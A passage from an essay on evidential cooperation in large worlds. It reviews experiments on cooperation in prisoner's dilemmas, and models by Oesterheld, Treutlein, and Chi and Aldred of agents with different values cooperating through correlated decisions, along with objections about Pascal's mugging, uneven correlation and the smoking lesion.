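When a player knows the other's move, her own choice can't be evidence about it. Someone who cooperates for evidential reasons should therefore stop once she learns what the other player did, even if he cooperated. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, observed roughly this pattern. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 80 Princeton undergraduates each played 40 one-shot games, six of which were prisoner's dilemmas. The dilemmas came in three versions. Students were told that the opponent had defected, told that he had cooperated, or told nothing about his choice. Across the 444 resulting sets of three choices, many students defected when they knew the opponent's choice, whatever it was, but cooperated when they didn't. In a computerised Newcomb's problem with 40 participants, most took one box.

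Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, point out that ordinary reciprocity can't explain this, because a reciprocator should be most willing to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated. In their model, a player acts as if her opponent will do whatever she does with probability α, and will choose independently with probability 1 − α. The chance that he cooperates, as she sees it, is therefore higher by exactly α if she cooperates than if she defects, so α is her perceived δ. Daley and Sadowski regard this as a cognitive error, though they note that an evidential decision theorist would behave the same way.

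The model can be used to estimate a player's perceived δ by finding the payoffs at which she switches from cooperating to defecting. This estimate assumes that nothing else makes her cooperate. Shafir and Tversky explained their results differently, by saying that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn. A student who never works out that defecting has the higher payoff whatever the other player does may cooperate without any belief about δ.

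A recent experiment reproduced the effect but leaves the same doubt. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026), 72 students each played 50 rounds in each of three conditions. They cooperated in 19.9 per cent of rounds when they knew the opponent had defected, 30.1 per cent when they knew he had cooperated, and 35.9 per cent when they didn't know his move. The researchers also used response times to separate a player's initial leaning from the preference she formed while deliberating. On average, the initial leaning towards cooperation was about the same whether players knew the opponent had cooperated or didn't know his move, but deliberation favoured defection less strongly when they didn't know. Players who took their own choice as evidence of the opponent's might well behave like this, but so might players who found the unknown case harder to think through.

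The students believed they were playing other people on a local network, but the opponents were fictitious, so nobody's decision could have depended on theirs. An experiment of this kind can at most reveal what players believe about dependence. The 5.8-point gap between the last two conditions reflects how often the players' various reasons led them to cooperate at those particular payoffs, so it doesn't measure even the value of δ they believed in.

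A more informative test would compare an opponent whose choice is made but hidden with one who hasn't chosen yet. Daley and Sadowski cite the psychologist Ellen Langer, whose subjects bet more on a coin about to be flipped than on one already flipped but still covered. People under that illusion should cooperate less once the other player has sealed his answer. The timing shouldn't matter to evidential reasoners, which was the point of Hofstadter's envelopes.

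### Projection, kindness and twins

Social projection is psychologists' term for people's tendency to expect others to share their preferences and behave as they do. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* cites evidence that people in social dilemmas expect others to choose whichever strategy they themselves prefer, and mentions a Bayesian argument that they are right to do so, since one's own choice is a sample of one. The paper also suggests that a self-interested player who expects most others to match her has no reason not to cooperate. That is not true with Hofstadter's payoffs, where a player who expects 60 per cent of the others to match her should defect even if she treats her own choice as evidence of theirs.

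The evidence of projection is also hard to interpret. If cooperators expect more cooperation than defectors do, they may have inferred it from their own choice, or they may have cooperated because they already expected it. δ, as a player sees it, is the gap between her own two conditional expectations, which can't be read off from a gap between two groups of people. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* treats projection as a psychological mechanism that isn't necessarily rational.

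Some theorists have turned projection into a formal prediction, called co-action equilibrium, for symmetric one-shot games. Berger (2018), in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, tested it experimentally in a simple two-option game and found no evidence of social projection. The game was not a prisoner's dilemma, so projection could still play a part in prisoner's dilemmas, but the result makes it harder to treat projection as a general habit of mind.

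People often cooperate for reasons unrelated to dependence. In *Unrewarded Cooperation*, Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025) recruited 98 people online and put them in groups of seven. A defector always received the full reward. A cooperator received it only if at least four of the seven cooperated, and otherwise got less. Cooperating could therefore never earn a larger reward than defecting, and even seven perfect copies would have gained nothing by it. Participants still cooperated in 62 per cent of rounds. Playing ten rounds with the same group might have encouraged some of them, but 68 per cent had already cooperated in the first round.

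Konovalov and colleagues explain this by concern for other people's payoffs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) offers a related theory of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which people cooperate because of what they believe about each other's altruism. Such a player needs to think the other is likely to cooperate, but she doesn't need to think this more likely if she cooperates herself, so her δ could be zero.

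The same problem affects evidence about people who really are alike. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* suggests that people with shared beliefs and a common identity are more likely to ascribe their own reasoning to one another, and notes that cooperation is more common within groups than between them. But group members may also cooperate because they like each other better. Twins are an extreme case. They reportedly cooperate with each other more than strangers do, but they are also usually fond of each other and will meet again. Comparing identical with fraternal twins would help only if the two kinds were equally close. It would be more direct to ask each twin how likely the other is to cooperate if she does and if she doesn't, and then test whether the difference between her two answers predicts her choice.

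## A costly chance to serve another agent's values

In the games so far, both players wanted money and disagreed only about who should have it. Oesterheld's central example is a dilemma between agents who want different things and live too far apart to affect each other. One of them cares only about reducing involuntary suffering, and her part of the world has little of it left. If she keeps reducing it, she gains 1 by her own values. She could instead use the same resources to create a society of happy people who make art and do science, which would be worth nothing to her but 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things.

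Somewhere out of her reach, another agent cares mainly about art and about how interesting the world is. His surroundings already hold most of what he could wish for, but they also contain wars, lonely people and suffering animals. Suppose he can add a little more art, which is worth 1 to him, or relieve much of this suffering, which is worth 100 to the suffering reducer. Cooperating here means serving the other agent's values, with *b* = 100 and *c* = 1. The suffering reducer's payoffs come first:

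| | Art lover relieves suffering | Art lover adds more art |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering reducer creates the society** | 100, 100 | 0, 101 |
| **Suffering reducer reduces suffering** | 101, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a causal decision theorist would defect in either position. But each agent gets 100 by its own values if both cooperate, and only 1 if both defect. The suffering reducer prefers mutual cooperation even though she judges the result entirely by how much suffering there is. She creates the society because doing so is evidence that the art lover is relieving suffering.

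She compares 100 units of relief in his world with 1 unit in hers, without counting what the society is worth to him. That value still matters because he has to make the same kind of calculation and would have no reason to cooperate if he had nothing to gain. As in the earlier game with the same *b* and *c*, δ only has to exceed 0.01.

Neither agent will ever find out what the other did, so neither can reward or punish the other. Oesterheld points out that pretending to help is therefore useless here. In ordinary exchanges, where people respond to what they see, someone who pretends convincingly may do as well as someone who helps, but the art lover will never see what the suffering reducer does. If she makes only an empty gesture, she has evidence that agents who think as she does are making empty gestures too. Nobody that far away can arrange the choices she faces, so they can't set a trap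 for her as a known cooperator. She can still be exploited in a single exchange, because if the art lover defects while she cooperates, he gets 101 and she gets 0.

### The large world

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that real agents are in this position. It requires a universe with a great many agents. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, list three ways the universe could be that large, any one of which would be enough: space may be infinite, cosmic inflation may have produced many separate "bubble" universes, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies a growing number of parallel branches. They acknowledge that a finite universe might contain too few agents, since estimates of how rare intelligent life is vary widely.

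In ECL, the suffering reducer treats her own decision as evidence of what everyone who reasons about such choices as she does will decide. She doesn't model the art lover in particular. ECL is easily confused with acausal trade, in which one agent helps another on condition that the other helps in return, and each typically tries to simulate the other to check. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, ECL has no such condition.

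The two agents' acts are very different, so the correlation must be between their policies. Oesterheld describes the policy as serving other agents' goals whenever those agents would gain much more than the agent helping them would lose. People disagree about whether the correlation remains when agents have different values, but I will assume for now that it does.

### Helping several agents at random

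With more than two agents, an agent is usually helped by a different agent from the one it helps. Oesterheld works out a symmetric case in which the choices of *n* agents are perfectly correlated, so they all cooperate or all defect. Each can either gain *c* for its own values or provide *b* to each of *k* randomly chosen members of the group. He assumes that no agent's goals help or hinder another's and that everyone's units are comparable.

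If one agent defects, everyone defects, and she gets *c*. If she cooperates, there are *n* acts of cooperation, and she has a *k*/*n* chance of being among the beneficiaries of each. Her expected return is therefore

*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b* = *kb*

and cooperation pays when *kb* > *c*. The size of the group has dropped out. A larger group has more givers in it, but each of them is less likely to choose her.

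When each act helps one agent, this is the familiar condition that *b* must exceed *c*. When each act helps many, cooperation can be worthwhile even if no recipient gains as much as the giver loses. Suppose that by giving up 1, an agent can give ten others 0.2 each. She can expect to receive ten such gifts herself, worth 2 altogether, so she should cooperate.

Oesterheld concludes that in this idealised case agents should give their own values no priority over those of the other members. If *k* is 1 and *b* is even slightly more than *c*, each agent should serve a stranger's values instead of its own. This very demanding result depends on perfect correlation. If δ were 0.5, the stranger would have to gain at least twice what the giver lost.

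### Many weak correlations

Oesterheld doesn't rely on perfect correlation among distant strangers, which is not credible. He supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents don't correlate with us at all, and that our cooperating makes each of the remaining agents only 1 per cent more likely to cooperate. With a billion such remaining agents, he says, we can expect ten million more cooperators if we cooperate.

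The number sounds decisive, but what an agent gets out of it depends on where the ten million direct their help. Suppose each cooperator helps *k* of the other *n* − 1 members of the correlated group, chosen at random. If an agent cooperates, she can expect δ(*n* − 1) additional cooperators, each with a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of helping her. Her expected return from correlated cooperation is

δ(*n* − 1) × *k*/(*n* − 1) × *b* = δ*kb*

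Group size again doesn't affect the result. If each act helps one member, the return is δ*b*, as in a two-player game. In Oesterheld's example δ is 0.01, so with *b* = 100 and *c* = 1 an agent who cooperates gives up 1 and expects 1 in return, despite the ten million extra cooperators. A group of a trillion would produce ten billion extra cooperators and leave her no better off. If *b* were 50, she would lose 0.5 on average.

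Help that reaches many recipients does make a difference. If each act provides 100 to ten members at the same total cost of 1, the expected return rises to 10. If it provides 100 to everyone, the return grows in proportion to the group, and cooperating is overwhelmingly better even at a tiny δ. (All this assumes that the help goes to correlated agents. Any that goes to others reduces the return.)

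There is some reason to think that acts in a large world help many agents at once, because agents can share values. When the art lover relieves suffering, he helps every suffering reducer anywhere who cares about suffering in his world. But if the suffering reducer cooperates, her choice is also evidence that other suffering reducers are spending resources on art, which she counts as a loss.

Chi and Aldred's model includes both effects. There are a million agents, of whom 10,000 share the chooser's values and the rest have values that are neutral from her point of view. Each agent can produce $1 worth of what it values, or $3 worth of value divided equally among all million agents. Since 1 per cent of the agents share the chooser's values, those values get three cents from each cooperator. The chooser's decision makes each agent who shares her values 0.002 more likely to do the same, and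 each of the others 0.001 more likely. The contributions to her values are then:

| | If she defects | If she cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Her own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents who share her values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | **$21.00** | **$30.33** |

Cooperating is better by about $9, although no agent's choice depends on hers by more than 0.2%. If the population were ten times as large, with the same proportions, both totals would grow roughly tenfold, to about $201 and $303, and cooperating would still be better. Halving or doubling both degrees of dependence would also make little difference to the comparison.

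The ratio between the two dependences matters much more. If the chooser's decision made agents who share her values 0.004 more likely to follow her, and the other figures stayed the same, defecting would yield about $41 and cooperating about $31. Defecting becomes the better choice when the first dependence is roughly three times the second, because cooperating here produces three times as much value as defecting.

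In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) derives a more general condition. He sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances, and assumes that everyone in the world contributes separately to the total value each agent sees in it. In a large population, an agent's own contribution hardly affects her total. An exchange benefits her type if the gain from other types' cooperation exceeds the loss from her own type's cooperation, weighting each by how common she thinks the type is.

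Assuming perfect correlation, the suffering reducer who cooperates gains 100 for every art lover and loses 1 for every fellow suffering reducer. She should cooperate unless she thinks suffering reducers outnumber art lovers by more than 100 to 1. If she were sure that every agent was of her own type, she would have nobody to trade with.

Oesterheld thinks it unlikely that the effects would cancel out because some agents were negatively correlated with her, so that her cooperation made them more likely to defect. Someone who believes that 0.1 per cent of agents cooperate, and then learns that a randomly chosen one does, would naturally raise that estimate, if only slightly. He also gives a mathematical limit. The variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative, so the average covariance between pairs of agents can't be very negative. In a group of *n* agents, the average is at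 least −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is very close to zero for a group of a billion, but it can be as high as 1/4. This doesn't prove that the average is positive, and one unusual agent could still be negatively correlated with most of the others.

Causalists already regard correlations between agents' choices as irrelevant, so adding more of them won't persuade them. The most familiar case is a large election, where one person's decision to vote may be evidence that many like-minded people are voting, and the result matters to all of them. Neal defends the causalist answer here too, so on his view a voter shouldn't count what her choice indicates about others as a reason to vote.

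### Is this a Pascal's mugging?

In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small payment and promises an enormous reward. The stranger can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile on average, however unlikely the promise is to be true. Most people think a theory is flawed if it implies they should pay. ECL can look similar, because it also involves multiplying a very small number by a very large one.

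Oesterheld replies that the small number plays a different role here than in a mugging. He imagines a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is unlikely to be blue, but the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. Similarly, someone with a weak influence on each of very many agents can be almost certain of influencing many of them, whereas the victim of a mugging will almost certainly get nothing for her money.

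His billion agents illustrate this. Suppose each cooperates with probability 0.11 if the chooser cooperates and 0.10 if she defects, and that their choices are otherwise independent. She can then expect 110 million cooperators if she cooperates and 100 million if she defects, and the actual number will probably be within about 20,000 of the expected one. Her cooperation would therefore very likely come with close to ten million more cooperators.

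The amount she herself receives may be much less predictable. If each cooperator gives 100 to one random member of the group, her chance of getting anything is about 10.4 per cent if she cooperates and 9.5 per cent if she defects. Roughly nine times out of ten, she will give up 1 and receive nothing. If each cooperator instead divides the 100 equally among all the members, she will receive almost exactly 11 if she cooperates and almost exactly 10 if she defects. Her expected gain is 1 either way, but it is nearly certain only in the second case. That case is closer to the position of the suffering reducer, who benefits from relief wherever it occurs.

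So a large population can make a risky return reliable, which answers the objection that cooperators are betting on a remote possibility. But it doesn't make the return larger than what they give up. In this example the cooperator gives up 1 to gain 1, so being nearly certain of the gain gives her no reason to cooperate.

The reply also depends on the other agents' choices being largely independent of each other, apart from their link with hers. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* concedes that the charge would be fair if a chooser had a low probability of influencing everyone and a high probability of influencing no one. With a billion agents and a 1 per cent chance of influencing them all, she would influence ten million on average, but there would be a 99 per cent chance that she influenced nobody. The paper suggests that few people would see their influence this way unless they were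 already very confident of causal decision theory.

That may be too quick. The agents are supposed to reason alike, so their choices may all depend on the same unsettled point, such as whether agents with very different values approach the problem in the same way. If they don't, there is no dependence between their choices, however many agents there are. Someone who cooperates because the population is vast, but gives the shared assumption only a 1 in a million chance of being true, is acting much like the mugger's victim. If she gives it a 30 per cent chance, she is taking an ordinary risk. The difference depends on her confidence in that assumption, not on how weakly she influences any one agent.

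A similar worry applies to people who cooperate without believing in the argument. In 2021, MacAskill and colleagues proposed an "evidentialist's wager", which says that even a person who thinks EDT is probably wrong should act as it recommends, because much more depends on the choice if EDT is right and there are many correlated agents than if CDT is right. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that this resembles a Pascal's mugging for someone who is nearly certain of CDT, but denies that anyone should be that certain.

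An infinite universe raises a separate difficulty. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain $1 by defecting or $10 by cooperating, the total is infinite either way, and ordinary arithmetic with infinities doesn't rank one outcome above the other. According to the same authors, anyone choosing in an infinite world faces this problem, and several proposed solutions would rank the $10 outcome higher.

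### What makes the favour worth doing

All these calculations assume that the favour is worth *b* to somebody. According to Oesterheld, this requires the other agents to care about the state of the world, including the part where the cooperator acts. The cooperator must also be able to learn roughly what they value and have the power to provide it, and the exchange must leave everyone better off than if each had served its own values.

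Suppose the art lover cares only about art in his own part of the universe. The society that the suffering reducer creates is then worth 0 to him instead of 100, so he would lose 1 by relieving suffering and gain nothing from her cooperation. An agent who reasons as she does would see this and defect in his place, so her cooperation gives her no reason to expect him to relieve any suffering. She loses 1 by cooperating and gains nothing, unless she is also correlated with others who can gain from such exchanges.

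Oesterheld invents an extreme case, the Namuhs, who are expert in decision theory and think about cooperation much as we would. They care only about other Namuhs, who can't exist under our laws of physics, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs. We can therefore do nothing for them, however strongly our decisions correlate with theirs. Purely selfish agents are in much the same position, since a distant cooperator can't send them food or money. People who care only about following moral rules themselves also gain nothing from better outcomes elsewhere.

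Few people are so extreme. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, only 23.6 per cent called themselves consequentialists, but 68.2 per cent would pull the switch in the trolley problem, killing one person to save five. He infers that people who reject consequentialism often still care about consequences. But he also notes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child drowning nearby, yet give relatively little to charity and prefer local causes when they do. If they care even less about the rest of the universe, *b* may be small even when the favour is large.

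It is harder to know what distant agents value than to care about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a future designed without one small part of them could be almost worthless to us. In his example, an agent that understood all our values except our dislike of repetition might fill the universe with a single perfect experience, played over and over. If other agents' values are equally fragile, well-meant favours will often be useless to them.

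Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile than that. A world of repetitive happiness may be dull, but he considers it far better than a world full of suffering. What a cooperator provides also only has to suit many correlated agents, not a particular species. How easy this is depends on how values are distributed. If they form small, widely separated clusters, she may please nobody when she gets them slightly wrong. If they are spread continuously over one region, the same mistake will benefit agents whose values differ slightly from those she had in mind.

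A smaller *b* can represent this uncertainty. If the suffering reducer thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that anyone will value the society she creates, and others are equally unsure what she values, the expected benefit falls from 100 to 5. At a δ of 0.5, she should still cooperate. At a δ of 0.1, she should not, because each agent would give up 1 for an expected return of 0.5.

Even agents whose values are well known may be impossible to help. Oesterheld describes a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want new and interesting mathematical knowledge to exist somewhere. Once one of them has proved a theorem, a second proof elsewhere adds nothing they value. A less gifted cooperator who worked on mathematics for their sake would probably repeat work they had already done or would soon do anyway.

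Finally, a favour can help its recipient without producing a net gain. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples rule separate universes, with a hundred tons of steel each. The queen can't make paperclips from steel she uses for staples. If each ruler is equally good at making both, then *b* equals *c*, and they gain nothing by cooperating even if they are perfectly correlated. If the correlation is any weaker, each should expect to lose by cooperating.

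The outcome is worse if production becomes more efficient with scale. Suppose output is the square of the tons of steel used. A ruler who puts all hundred tons into one product makes 10,000 units of it. If both rulers divide their steel equally between the two products, together they make only 5,000 paperclips and 5,000 staples, half of what they would have made if each had ignored the other and made only the product it values.

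The suffering reducer and the art lover are in the opposite situation, because each has already done most of what is easy in its own world. Treutlein models such diminishing returns with two types of agent that have equal resources. If the value of resources rises with their square root, and each type thinks that half of all other agents belong to the other type, the best even exchange makes both about 41 per cent better off. The gain falls to about 5 per cent if each thinks a quarter of other agents belong to the other type, and to about 0.6 per cent if each thinks a tenth do, because agents who think the other type is rarer expect less help and offer less. Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly when returns diminish faster, as when value rises with the logarithm of resources. But with square-root returns and a rare partner, the gain is so small that a slight mistake about what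 the other type values could eliminate it.

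## Players who reason alike but want different things

The suffering reducer gains by helping the art lover only if her decision is evidence about his. But because they want such different things, they may not decide in similar ways. If her decision is evidence only about other suffering reducers, then by cooperating she learns that they too are spending resources on art instead of on reducing suffering.

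DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and probably those of advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. How much this weakens the case for ECL depends on the size of that difference.

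### When the dependence is uneven

With only one other agent, the condition for cooperating is still δ*b* > *c*, where δ now measures the dependence between two agents with different values. If δ is 0.05, *b* must be more than 20 times *c*. If a favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and is worth 100 to the recipient, the giver can expect 5 in return for cooperating. If it is worth 10, she can expect only 0.5 and should defect.

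In a large world, as in Chi and Aldred's model, the result depends mainly on how these links compare with her links to agents who share her values. Let δₛ be the degree of dependence between her and each of the *n*ₛ other suffering reducers, and δₒ the degree of dependence between her and each of *n*ₒ art lovers. If each favour benefits everyone who holds the values it serves, cooperating is better when the expected gain from art lovers exceeds the expected loss from other suffering reducers:

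δₒ*n*ₒ*b* > δₛ*n*ₛ*c*

If the two groups are the same size, *b*/*c* has to exceed δₛ/δₒ. With a million agents in each group and *c* = 1, the figures for a suffering reducer who cooperates are:

| δₛ | δₒ | *b* | Expected gain from art lovers | Expected loss from other suffering reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 100 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
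| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

In the first row, a favour worth 10 is still worth doing at a δₒ of 0.05, because the other suffering reducers follow her just as weakly as the art lovers do. In the next two rows, the other suffering reducers do exactly what she does, and the threshold is 20 again. The last row shows the extreme form of DiGiovanni's worry, where cooperating loses her far more than the 1 she gives up herself, because a million others who want what she wants each give up 1 too.

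*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports an estimate from Oesterheld that gives some idea of the margin for error. He thinks acting on ECL is worth about as much to his values as multiplying his own resources, and those of strongly correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. If cooperators gave everything to other values, as they do in the table, the gain would be 1.5 to 5 times the loss. Someone who overestimated δₒ relative to δₛ by more than a factor of five would then lose by cooperating.

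### Common origins

There is a plausible reason to expect a large difference between δₛ and δₒ. When two agents respond to an unfamiliar argument in the same way, the most likely explanation is often a common origin, such as the same genes, upbringing or designer. Agents with a common origin also tend to have similar values. Suppose the suffering reducer considers the dilemma on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a stranger in another galaxy, who also accepts EDT, considers it too. She wants the same things on both days, and most people would sooner bet that her two answers match than that hers match the stranger's.

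Accepting the same decision theory doesn't close this gap. Under EDT, each agent must estimate δ herself. If two agents who follow EDT form beliefs differently or have seen different evidence, one may estimate δ at 0.1 and the other at almost zero. One will then cooperate and the other defect, although both apply the rule correctly.

A common origin also makes it harder to know whom to help. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* acknowledges that agents may fall into several clusters of decision-making processes and be correlated only within their own cluster. It suggests that the values in a narrow cluster might still roughly represent those of a much larger set of agents, such as all civilisations that evolved. This is doubtful if common origins explain most of the correlation. The agents correlated with the suffering reducer would then mostly resemble her, and any with different values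 might want something unusual. If she supported art because it is popular across the universe, she would mainly be helping agents whose choices don't depend on hers. To do better, she would have to predict the unusual values of agents similar to her, and trivial details of their lives might determine which of them decide as she does.

Such details might also weaken the correlation. A person's response to an argument can depend on her mood, or on who explained it to her. If the suffering reducer would have decided differently after a bad night's sleep, her decision is poor evidence about anyone else's. In an exchange between two agents, this could easily bring δ*b* below *c*. In a large world, though, it also weakens her correlation with other suffering reducers, so it gives her a reason to defect only if it weakens her correlation with agents who have different values more than with those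 who share hers.

### Can values and decision methods vary independently?

Oesterheld considers the objection that an agent may be correlated only with very close copies of itself, which would share most of its values. He doubts this, though he grants that firm conclusions are difficult without an agreed theory of how agents should assign conditional probabilities. Decision theories, as currently understood, are compatible with a very wide range of minds. An agent that follows EDT can estimate conditional probabilities in many ways and can want anything.

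Oesterheld also answers a more radical version of the objection. Some moral realists, who believe moral facts are as real as scientific ones, think that all rational agents who investigate morality will end up accepting the same moral facts. If so, agents who had found the right decision theory might also have found the right values, and they would have no differences to trade over. He replies that several decision theories support cooperation, so agents don't have to find a uniquely correct one. He adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik both take non-causal considerations seriously but have very different values.

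He expects values to differ mainly because decision theories, as people now discuss them, concern how to achieve goals and not which goals to have. In a donation game with money, each of twenty players can take $5 or give $2 to every other player, so each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. He imagines twenty pure sadists playing this game for hours in which to torture a slave. If they decide in similar enough ways, each should cooperate and get 38 hours instead of 5. Morally they ought to defect, but a decision theory that told them so would no longer serve their goals.

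This is a good argument that agents can share a decision method without sharing values. It shows less about how strongly their decisions depend on each other. People of any height can have any eye colour, but a person's height may still be evidence about her eye colour if both run in families. Oesterheld accepts that values and decision methods may be correlated in practice, but thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to make much difference to ECL. The calculation above specifically requires that enough art lovers' decisions depend on the suffering reducer's, and that this dependence is not too much weaker than the dependence between her decisions and those of other suffering reducers.

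### Estimates that no one can check

Experience might never bring even highly intelligent agents to agree about how strong the dependence is. A cooperator's estimate of δ combines two predictions, one about what the other agent will do if she cooperates and one about what he will do if she defects. She will make only one of these choices, so at most one of the predictions can ever be compared with an outcome. Two agents could therefore be equally good at predicting everything that actually happens and still disagree widely about what would have been likely otherwise.

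Suppose *b* = 100 and *c* = 1, and that the suffering reducer estimates δ at 0.05 while the art lover estimates it at 0.005. She expects a return of 5, which is more than *c*, so she cooperates, while he expects only 0.5 and defects. Even if each learned what the other had done, neither would have to admit an error, because each could still believe the same thing about what the opposite choice would have led to.

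She should therefore allow for such disagreement in her own estimate. If half of all art lovers have habits of thought that lead them to estimate δ at almost nothing, they will defect whatever she does. If she ignored them when she estimated 0.05, she should lower her estimate to 0.025, which is still high enough for her to cooperate at these stakes. If nine-tenths of art lovers think this way, she should lower it to 0.005 and defect. Agents who share her history are more likely to share her habits of thought, which is another reason to expect δₛ to be larger than δₒ.

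An agent who plays many games with her neighbours can learn how their choices relate to hers, because she will sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, perhaps by accident. If she estimates δ badly, she will earn less than she could have, which gives her a reason to correct the estimate. But what she learns may not apply to agents in another galaxy, and if she wrongly assumes it does, she will never see results that would let her correct the mistake.

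### The smoking lesion

So far, the argument has counted all similarity between agents towards δ. A standard objection to EDT suggests that this is too simple. In the smoking lesion problem, Susan knows that smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because an underlying condition tends to cause both. Smoking wouldn't harm her, and she would enjoy it, so most people think she should smoke. But if smoking is evidence that she has the condition, EDT seems to imply that she should abstain to get better news about her health.

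Oesterheld discusses a version of Yudkowsky's in which the act is actually beneficial. People with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses, against which the gum gives some protection:

| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
| **Doesn't chew gum** | 99% die | 11% die |

Suppose a woman who hasn't been tested thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of having the gene if she chews gum, and a 10 per cent chance if she doesn't. She would put her risk of death at about 81 per cent if she chews and about 20 per cent if she doesn't. She would then give up chewing gum, even though it protects her, because chewing is evidence that she has the gene.

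The usual reply is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells and Arif Ahmed have developed. The gene presumably leads people to chew gum by making them want to, and the woman can notice whether she has that desire (the "tickle") before she decides. If she has it, she should already think she probably has the gene. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the gene, so her risk is about 81 per cent if she chews and 90 per cent if she doesn't. If she has no such desire and gives the gene a 10 per cent chance, the figures are about 16 and 20 per cent, so EDT favours chewing in both cases.

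Oesterheld compares this to finding wet grass when you know that a sprinkler was on. The sprinkler explains the wet grass, so the grass is no sign of rain. People in the study presumably chewed gum because they felt like it. But if the woman abstains because she has read the study and applied EDT, her reasoning explains her choice, so she learns little about her genes from it.

### What a cooperator's reasons reveal

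The tickle defence, which protects EDT from an embarrassing conclusion, also limits what a cooperator may infer from her own choice. Oesterheld's general rule is that an act done only for a certain reason is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. If Anna bandages her right arm because it is bleeding, she doesn't learn that people in general tend to bandage things. Likewise, someone who cooperates because she accepts the argument for superrationality learns nothing about people who reject it. Cooperating on those grounds with nineteen people who all make fun of the idea would be fairly pointless.

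One commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* raises the case of two agents who are alike except that one takes their correlation into account when she decides and the other doesn't. Taking it into account may break the correlation. She therefore has to ask whether his whole reasoning process, including anything he thinks about correlation, will have the same result as hers.

The same rule applies to the suffering reducer's inclinations. If she knows she is generous by nature, she should already have allowed for what this implies about agents with a similar nature, so acting generously adds little evidence about them. This partly answers the argument from common origins, because many of the traits relatives share are inclinations they can notice before they decide. What an agent's relatives do may therefore depend less on her final decision than their general resemblance to her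 suggests.

Oesterheld also thinks that the correlation in the gum problem is different in kind from the one that supports cooperation. A gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, whereas copies of one algorithm must logically return the same answer. Some decision theories, such as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, take account of the logical link but not the one created by the gene, so they recommend both chewing gum and cooperating. But the suffering reducer and the art lover run the same algorithm only if its description leaves out their values, and it isn't obvious that it should. DiGiovanni objects to the more basic assumption that it makes sense to regard yourself as an algorithm over and above the particular person carrying it out. He considers this a substantive claim that needs its own defence.

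When the suffering reducer is deciding, she doesn't yet know how her reasoning will end, and only some of that reasoning also concerns the art lover. Suppose she will cooperate only if she concludes both that the general argument for cooperating is sound and that this particular favour is worth the extra suffering. Other suffering reducers will reach the same conclusions on both points, so δₛ is 1. Art lovers will agree with her about the general argument, but they face an unrelated question about their own favour.

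If she thinks yes and no are equally likely on every question, an art lover will cooperate with probability 1/2 if she cooperates, because she must then have accepted the general argument. If she defects, there is only a 1/3 chance that she accepted it, so the probability that he cooperates falls to 1/6. The difference, δₒ, is 1/3. When the two groups are the same size, sharing this one abstract question is enough to make a favour worthwhile if *b* is more than three times *c*.

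The correlation is weak if she has thought about the general argument for years and is already 99 per cent sure that she accepts it. An art lover will cooperate with probability 0.5 if she cooperates and about 0.49 if she defects, since a refusal would almost certainly be due to her view of the particular favour. δₒ is about 0.01, so *b* has to be more than about 100 times *c*. Her confidence in the general argument works like the desire to chew gum, because she has already taken it into account. Her reason to cooperate on any particular occasion therefore weakens as she becomes more settled in favour of cooperation.

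### Committing to help

This difficulty would disappear if agents could decide the general question once and for all. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests such a decision in response to a related problem. Real choices don't come with one option labelled "cooperate". Suppose one agent can pay $1 to give another $10, and the other can send any amount of money back. It isn't clear how much the second agent must send for this to count as the same choice, or what either would do by default. If the first can also keep her dollar and give the other $1 at no cost, the two may disagree about whether this counts as cooperating or as doing nothing. Some people have apparently argued, in unpublished work, that such differences make ECL irrelevant.

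The proposed solution is for each agent to commit, from now on, to doing its best for the combined values of all the agents it cooperates with in this way. The suffering reducer and the art lover would then be making the same choice, even though they would later carry it out in very different ways. The proposal assumes that many different agents would find this commitment natural to consider, would be able to make it, and would be in reasonably similar situations when deciding whether to make it.

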